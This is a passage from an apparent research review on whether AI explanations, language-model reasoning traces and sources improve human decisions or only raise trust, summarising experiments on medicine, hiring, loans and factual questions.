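In another experiment that Guo and colleagues rescored, Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by using AIs about as accurate as their participants. About 1,600 online workers either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time, or answered law-school admission questions, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Among participants who had the AI's help, the comparison group saw its answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw highlighted words or written reasons. Some versions of these explanations supported only the AI's answer, some also supported its second choice, and some supported the second choice only when the AI was unsure. Experts had written some of the explanations, so a poor explanation method can't fully explain the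 results.

Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not improve people's accuracy, but it made them more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. By the formula above, this should leave accuracy roughly unchanged when the people and the AI are equally accurate, as they were here. If the AI had been much more accurate than the people, the same behaviour could have raised their accuracy and made the explanations look successful.

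Some experiments can't show whether explanations improve people's judgement or only persuade them to accept the AI's advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the AI's diagnostic advice was correct, so a clinician who accepted every recommendation without reading the explanation would have got a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that accepting wrong advice has different implications and say later work should test it.

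### Transparent models and strange apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people would do better if they could see the whole model instead of a summary of one prediction. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the features and the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions made practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from what people saw.

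People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output for a new apartment, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, such as greatly overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which studying the table of weights may have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

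Jacovi and colleagues warned against treating the ability to predict a model's output as a sufficient test of trust, and this experiment shows one reason. People could understand what the model would do and still not notice that it was wrong. The sample was large enough to take the result seriously, but the result covers only mistakes on unusual inputs. People may not need to see how a model works to notice that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom. If a model uses race to predict whether a defendant will flee, the weights could be the only thing on the screen that shows the fault.

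### Clinicians and a biased model

People who know little about apartment prices or incomes may be poor judges of an explanation, but clinicians should be much better at recognising a bad medical reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American hospitals. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

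The researchers gave clinicians predictions from a standard AI model for some cases and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these parts had little to do with the disease. This makes the study close to an ideal test of whether people reject a prediction when they see a bad reason for it.

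Without any AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from this figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model worsened clinicians' performance far more than the standard model improved it, and the explanations did not prevent this. Clinicians who saw explanations lost about two points less than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the images may have slightly increased the loss or prevented more than half of it. Clinicians who could see the irrelevant regions still did about nine points worse than they did with no AI.

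Unlike those of Bansal and colleagues, these results show no sign that explanations led people further astray. If the images had simply persuaded clinicians to accept predictions, they should have made the biased model more harmful. Instead, their estimated effect was slightly beneficial for both models.

Specialists reading brain scans also got most of their benefit from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans without help, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The second increase was not significant, and some of it may be due to practice, since the map always came last. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review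 rated as having a low risk of bias.

### The average effect on accuracy

The best current estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies used classification tasks and put different people in each group. The meta-analysis expresses each result as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the spread of individual scores.

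People who had an AI with explanations did better than people without any support by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had only the AI's predictions by just 0.09. If individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an AI with explanations would raise average accuracy by about six points, and explanations would account for about one of them. A randomly chosen person who saw explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person who saw only predictions about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

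Two earlier meta-analyses found similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles, and *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explanations compared with no support | Explanations compared with AI predictions alone |
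|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimate for explanations has barely changed across the three analyses, but it has become more precise, and the newest one is statistically significant. The analyses share some of their articles, so they are not independent confirmations. They also differ in how they separate explanations from predictions. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so the results for the scores that Zhang and colleagues showed contribute to their estimate for explanations. Haag classified some studies with confidence scores as AI support without explanations. The average came out nearly the same despite this difference, which is reassuring.

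Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, whether it reported how participants were assigned to groups or excluded afterwards. The 17 studies at low risk had an average effect of 0.05, which was not significant. The 12 that raised some concerns had an average effect of 0.11, and the four at high risk had an average effect of 0.28. Without those four, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant.

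The steady rise from 0.05 to 0.28 is weak evidence of a trend. The middle group's confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero, although the article gives a p-value of 0.02. In the 2024 version, studies with some concerns had an effect of −0.02, lower than that of studies at low risk. The effect was large in the worst studies in both versions, which is a good reason to discount those studies but doesn't show that every flaw makes explanations look a little better.

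The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02. In 2024 Haag had estimated the effect of counterfactuals at 0.17, so these figures can change a lot as new studies appear.

These are all effects on accuracy, which an explanation can raise by making people accept more advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. Haag could not test whether explanations helped more when the AI was more accurate, because too few studies reported the necessary data. A gain of 0.09 is therefore not evidence that people became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis of trust ratings found a somewhat larger effect, equivalent to about 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the studies differ, but explanations seem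 to increase people's trust in an AI more than they improve people's decisions.

### Used cars with an AI that is right half the time

Testing people with an inaccurate AI should show whether explanations mainly make them accept more advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 200 people in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's answer, and decided again, without learning which answers were right. About half the participants also saw feature attributions. The underlying classifier was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it got half of the cars wrong.

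On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help 0.6 times. The AI therefore lowered the average score by about 0.4 right answers out of 12. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can add to this harm by making an AI seem competent and responsible for the outcome.

The direct evidence for this is weak. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, or about 0.3 more per person. With 200 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.14 to be statistically significant. The researchers expected an increase in harmful switches, but this one could easily be due to chance. Beneficial switches hardly changed.

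Matschak and colleagues infer, mainly from ratings that participants gave after the task, that an explanation helps people scrutinise advice but also makes them trust the AI more, and that these two effects work against each other. Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it transparent also tended to consider it competent, which is a form of cognitive trust, and to hold it responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. Once the statistical model accounted for these beliefs, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches.

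This may well be true, but the experiment randomized only the explanations, not people's beliefs. People who had switched to the AI's answer several times might have rated it as competent to justify switching. The overall association between perceived transparency and switching was also almost the same for harmful switches (0.173) as for beneficial ones (0.174). That looks more like a general readiness to accept advice than a particular weakness for bad advice.

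### Loan applications and misleading confidence

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, assigned 288 people to six groups to compare four kinds of explanation. One group had no AI, and one saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information plus one kind of explanation: similar past applications, feature attributions, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. After eight practice cases with feedback, participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications without feedback and earned 12 pence for each right decision. They read that the AI was 83% accurate, but the researchers had chosen cases on which it was right only five times out of eight.

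People were much more likely to follow high-confidence predictions, but in this set of cases only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. Zhang and colleagues had found that confidence scores make people rely on an AI more selectively, but this is useful only if the scores are accurate for the cases at hand.

Cau and Spano predicted that feature attributions would produce the most accurate decisions, but they did not. No kind of explanation passed the researchers' preset threshold for significance, even though the baseline was a group with no AI, which is easier to beat than a group given the AI's predictions.

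Counterfactuals did better in an unplanned analysis. Cau and Spano report that when the AI was right, counterfactuals increased reliance but tended to reduce accuracy. These cannot both be true on a yes-or-no question, since anyone who accepts a right prediction gives the right answer. Most likely, both figures describe the difference between counterfactuals' effect when the AI was right and their effect when it was wrong. If so, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a right decision when the AI was wrong and had little effect when it was right.

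That would be a real improvement in discrimination, which is what designers of explanations hope for. But the result comes from an unplanned analysis with about 48 people in each group and only three wrong predictions. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions. Since Haag's average for counterfactuals is close to zero, it is sensible to wait for a replication.

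### Are the experiments to blame?

Defenders of explanations can reply that experiments like these were unlikely to show a benefit, because most participants are lay people doing an unfamiliar task. Cau and Spano's participants, for example, rated their experience of approving loans at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Someone who doesn't know what makes a borrower reliable can't tell whether an explanation gives a good reason for rejecting a loan.

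This objection applies to many of the studies, but it can't explain the results from medicine. Hospital clinicians know that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, and neurosurgeons know where to look on a brain scan. In both groups, explanations added little to the effect of the predictions. Perhaps clinicians need training to read coloured regions on an X-ray, or perhaps they hardly look at them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from scans took 17.2 seconds per image with predictions and 19.6 seconds when they also had explanations, not a significant difference. Clinicians who only glance at a highlighted region may not consider whether it is a good reason for the prediction.

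The tasks are also artificial. Online workers have only a few cents at stake, so they may skip an explanation that a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home would study. Jabbour and colleagues recruited real clinicians, but the clinicians weren't treating real patients. None of the experiments described here tests decisions with serious consequences, so explanations may help more when the decision matters. They may also help less, because a doctor with a full waiting room has less time to read them than a study participant does.

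The difference in ability between the AI and the user is a problem mainly for favourable results like Lai and Tan's. It weakens Bansal and colleagues' finding less than most, because their AIs were no more capable than their users.

A study can also miss the benefit of a good explanation if the AI is very accurate. When the AI is right 95% of the time, even an explanation that exposed every error could raise accuracy by only five percentage points over accepting all its answers. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model left much more room for improvement, but explanations restored little of the accuracy clinicians lost by using it.

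Explanations don't always persuade people, either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants were told that an AI was right about 76% of the time. They were 49.8% accurate after seeing its answer and 48.8% accurate after also seeing explanations. Accepting more of its answers would have made them much more accurate, but with explanations only their confidence rose. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), by Alufaisan and colleagues, even confidence was no higher with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. So the finding that explanations make people accept right and wrong advice alike does not always hold.

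Sample size is a more serious problem for individual studies. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. With 100 per group, it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A single study that finds no significant benefit therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit. The case that explanations add little depends on the pooled results, which include 7,706 participants in the comparison with AI predictions alone.

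Those results suggest that adding an explanation to a prediction usually changes accuracy very little, among experts as well as lay people. They don't show that explanations generally make decisions worse, because the average effect is slightly above zero and the harm in the used-car experiment could be due to chance. Apart from the unplanned result on loans, the experiments that looked separately at wrong predictions give no firm evidence that explanations help people reject them.

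An average can conceal explanations that work well in some settings and badly in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated from their nine articles that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The larger set of studies is more uniform. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation beyond chance disappeared and the average stayed at about 0.10. Those five are worth studying separately, because designers can learn more from an explanation that clearly helps or harms than from dozens that do neither.

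## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, whereas an image classifier that labels a mole needs a separate program to work out which parts of the picture affected the label. Suppose the doctor uploads her photograph to a chatbot and asks if the mole looks dangerous. The chatbot replies that it is probably benign, because it is small and evenly coloured and has a smooth border. Chatbots usually give reasons like these, even when the user only wants an answer.

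The reasons language models give for their answers are usually fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. If a saliency map highlights a ruler in a photo of a skin lesion, it looks odd, so a doctor has some chance of noticing the problem, but a chatbot's wrong answer may come with a paragraph that reads like a dermatologist's report.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and also why a wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph in support of each. Participants later rated how well these replies justified the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

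### Whether the text describes the computation

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output. The paragraphs in that experiment could not be faithful, because the experimenters had chosen the answers themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a chatbot's explanation as reasons to believe the answer, whatever produced it.

Users may not make this distinction. Kim and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who had just used ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its replies explained somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from its step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, and one of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

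A reasoning trace may be unfaithful even though the model generates it before its answer, not afterwards. Models perform better when they generate traces, but Palod and colleagues cite studies in which traces did not faithfully reflect how models reached their answers, and others in which traces did not need to be meaningful for models to answer correctly. They also report that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

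An unfaithful explanation cannot support what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which is trust based on how the system actually reasons, but it can still be a good argument. If a chatbot writes a proof and a mathematician can verify every step, the result is correct however the chatbot found it.

People may be unable to tell which explanations are faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw one kind of explanation at a time found unfaithful ones as trustworthy as genuine ones.

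### Full traces and summaries

Many users never see a full trace. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show people what seem to be summaries. They cite company documents from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have changed what they display since. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes the full traces of its reasoning model R1 available.

A reasoning trace and its summary can read very differently. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek R1 had to evaluate an integral. Its trace contains a shortcut, a doubt about whether the shortcut is always valid, a second derivation of it, and remarks on how to format the answer. The summary, which a different model wrote, gives only the shortcut and the calculation.

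A summary of a model's reasoning trace is much quicker to read than the trace, but it leaves out hesitations that might help a user notice a wrong answer. It is also a new piece of text, so it can misrepresent the trace, which may itself misrepresent the model's computation.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people, who each used ChatGPT-4o in June 2024 to answer three questions while thinking aloud. One question was whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people still agreed in nine. When people agreed with ChatGPT, their average confidence was about the same whether its answer was right (5.97 out of 7) or wrong (6.15).

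Participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed only three of 47 answers, all for the better. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so the follow-up prompts more often made people surer of their answers than led them to change them.

Sources seemed to help more. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant believed its answer until they checked the sources. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources.

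This study was only preliminary because it had so few participants. Kim and colleagues followed it with a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional language model. The text of the replies came from ChatGPT-4o and the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants received no feedback, and they could click on the sources but were asked not to search the web.

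The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of people's final answers. It can be calculated from the other two columns because there were as many right replies as wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
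| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

If we average the rows with and without sources, explanations increased acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. People's own accuracy rose by only one point. This is roughly what we would expect if explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with predictive models. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, from 71% to 28% when Theta's answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

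Sources, by contrast, helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they raised acceptance of right answers by 4 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 8. But participants clicked on a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. In the think-aloud study the click rate was 64%, perhaps partly because a researcher was watching.

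When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click. Some of this difference may come from clickers being more careful in general, since people chose whether to click. Those who clicked took about twice as long and accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links that chatbots provide. Biswas and Lin cite evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the claim. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants said the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible.

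Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Encouragingly, some people noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answers. The two groups of answers were to different questions, though, so people may have been more likely to doubt those three anyway.

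### When the user has information the AI lacks

A user may know something the model has no access to. A doctor might know that her patient's mother died of melanoma, while the chatbot has only a photograph of the patient's skin. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang tested whether showing a model's reasoning affects how well people use such knowledge.

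In one study, 752 participants decided whether to hire imaginary job candidates. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired, and participants studied ten past decisions to work out the pattern. For each new candidate, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for every right decision.

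In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI saw the scores for personality fit. In the next 20, only the participants saw them, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have the scores. The researchers had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second, so a good decision-maker should follow the AI less often in the second half.

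The recommendations came from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw only a recommendation, another also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs of reasoning, which the researchers called extensive.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
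| Gain in accuracy from first half to second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups followed the AI less once they had the extra information, and all became much more accurate. But people who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often than people who didn't, and their accuracy improved less. With extensive reasoning, agreement in the second half was 4.4 percentage points higher than with no reasoning, and the gain in accuracy was 3.2 points smaller.

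"Trust" in the paper's title means agreement with the AI's recommendations. The researchers asked people about their trust in AI before the task, but based their conclusions about increased trust on how often people's final decisions matched the recommendations. People may have found the reasoning persuasive in particular cases without forming a higher opinion of the AI.

The smaller gain in accuracy also has two possible sources. Chen, Gao and Liang say that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. A group that starts higher gains less even if it does as well as the other group in the second half. So people's neglect of their own knowledge doesn't explain all of the 3.2 points, although the higher agreement in the second half suggests that it explains some of them.

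The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's full reasoning as three reasons that supported Gemini's decision, and instructed that model to make the text sound like someone "figuring things out in the moment". People saw this text, not the raw trace, appear on the screen one word at a time. This removed any real hesitation from the trace but kept the impression of live thought. The text is a reasonable imitation of the summaries in commercial products, but full traces might have had a different effect.

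### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

People might rely on a model less if they noticed mistakes in its reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, write step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture was morally acceptable. They left some of the reasoning unchanged and introduced mistakes into the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or its description. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

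Each of 800 participants saw one picture with one piece of reasoning and its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. Half the verdicts matched the labels in a published collection of moral scenarios. These are marked as right in the table and the others as wrong, though people can reasonably disagree about some of them. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 7.

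| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Step missing | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People often noticed contradictions and invented claims, but overlooked most of the omitted steps. This makes sense, because to notice an omission a reader has to realise what ought to be there. Some of the omitted steps may also have been too obvious to need stating, in which case readers who did not report them were not being careless.

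The verdict affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. People trusted a system that invented details but reached the right verdict (3.02) more than one that reasoned soundly to a wrong one (1.97). Flaws in the reasoning still mattered. When the verdict was right, a contradiction or an invented detail lowered trust by about 1.4 points, so the abstract's claim that users often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning" is too strong.

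Park and colleagues also found that people who missed an error trusted the system nearly as much (3.12) as people who read sound reasoning (3.23), while people who reported the error trusted it much less (1.99). This fits the idea that errors reduce trust only when people notice them. But the researchers couldn't assign people to notice an error, and people who already disliked the verdict may have been quicker to call the reasoning faulty. The 27% who reported errors in sound reasoning for a wrong verdict suggest that this happens.

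Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 50.4% of the time when the tone was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident, while their trust hardly changed. These rates must include responses to sound reasoning, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed reasoning overall, which is higher than all three. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. Still, its effect was strongest for missing steps, which people were already the worst at noticing.

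In ordinary use, nobody asks readers whether the reasoning contains an error. If that question made participants more careful, people using a real chatbot would miss even more errors.

### Whether reasoning traces persuade or inform

Palod and colleagues compared the main kinds of text a language model can show with an answer. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The researchers wanted participants who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

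Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the third a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, the fourth an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth arguments both for and against the answer. DeepSeek V3, which had not produced the answers, wrote the arguments.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
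|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Another of the paper's tables gives slightly different results, in the form of precision and recall. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half the answers were wrong,

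wrong answers accepted = recall × (1/precision − 1)

For the full trace, this is 76.0% × (1/0.579 − 1), or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for the arguments on both sides. The choice of table therefore makes little difference.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" because both make people accept more answers, right or wrong, but their figures for the trace do not show this. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. On the signal-detection measure d′, the trace scored 0.57 and the two-sided arguments 0.54, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the trace or the two-sided arguments.

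Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column of the table). It was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own, but the other groups knew no more, so this implies that the explanations helped. Compared with the answer alone, the summary raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3, although Palod and colleagues claim that only the two-sided arguments did both.

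But these numbers are too uncertain to prove the opposite conclusion either. Each group made only 100 judgements about wrong answers, so a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Each person made four of those judgements, so the margin is larger if some people accept nearly everything. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments is well within that margin. The trace's effect on right answers is slightly outside the usual margin, but the apparent improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is within it. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people accept more right answers when they see a trace, but it doesn't establish how a trace affects their acceptance of wrong ones.

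Some of Palod and colleagues' analyses support their worry about persuasion. After each judgement, they asked participants whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants called a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right. These figures imply that they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When participants called a trace unhelpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

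A trace that people find convincing may therefore be the most dangerous kind, because they are more likely to notice that something is wrong when the trace is unconvincing. But another explanation is possible, because people said whether the trace was helpful after deciding whether the answer was right. Someone who has just accepted an answer is likely to speak well of the reasoning behind it.

The effect of a trace also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 63.6% with the trace and 80.0% with the answer alone. Perhaps people abandon what they know after reading a long, fluent trace, as they seemed to after reading the reasoning in the hiring experiment. However, the groups were already small, and these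 subgroups are smaller.

The helpfulness ratings also show how badly people can judge faithfulness. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the real trace. A different model wrote that argument from only the problem and the answer, with no record of how DeepSeek R1 had reached that answer.

### What more accurate models would change

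In the experiments with Theta and DeepSeek R1, half the answers and half the verdicts on moral behaviour were wrong. Researchers choose such a high error rate because they need enough wrong answers to study. But newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the benefits and harms of an explanation will be different.

If a model answered 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and explanations had the same effects as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people would accept about 83 more right answers and about three more wrong ones. An explanation that only made people more willing to accept any answer would therefore improve their accuracy by eight percentage points. It would still be harmful overall if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 25 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is plausible when the wrong answer misses a melanoma, but not when it misstates the population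 of Brazil.

This calculation assumes that people would treat a very accurate model as they treated Theta. They might check it less, because they would seldom find a mistake. The remaining mistakes might also be harder to find. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues looked for errors in the reasoning of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Missing steps were the most common error and the one their participants had noticed least. GPT-5.2 classified the errors, though human reviewers agreed with it on 92% of a sample.

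The result of the hiring experiment depends much less on how capable the model is. In the second half, the AI's recommendations were worse than people's own judgement because it lacked a fact that a better model would also have lacked. A chatbot that reads photographs better than any dermatologist still won't have information about the patient's mother unless the doctor provides it. If the chatbot's reasoning about the photograph is convincing enough, the doctor may forget that she has something to add.

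## What lets an explanation calibrate trust

An explanation, like the reasons shown for a predictive model's output, can calibrate trust only if it differs between right and wrong outputs and the user can see the difference. Looking for the difference must also be worth the effort. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment seemed to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones more clearly than most explanations do.

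Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give an example of an explanation that looks the same whether the AI is right or wrong. An AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights the words that influenced it most. The reviewer praises the special effects, but then complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. The highlighted praise would look just as convincing if the reviewer had loved the film.

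Sometimes an explanation can't help people tell a right prediction from a wrong one. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details. The AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. Any explanation based on those details will be the same for both applicants.

People can also miss a real difference, or not look for one at all. Park and colleagues' participants often didn't notice when a step was missing from a model's reasoning, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a source.

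### Explanations that people can check

Complementary performance means that a person working with an AI does better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help achieve this only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but to check a finished colouring, a person only has to look at each connection once.

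An explanation may let people confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. If an AI says that a maze exit can be reached and draws a path that crosses a wall, that path is invalid, but another path to the exit may exist. Whether people can check the answer also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, though people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

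To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 published results. They judged that the explanations in five of them let people verify the AI's answers, and all five showed complementary performance. They judged that the explanations in the other 24 did not let people do this. Of those 24, 21 showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but people also achieved it with just the AI's answers and confidence scores.

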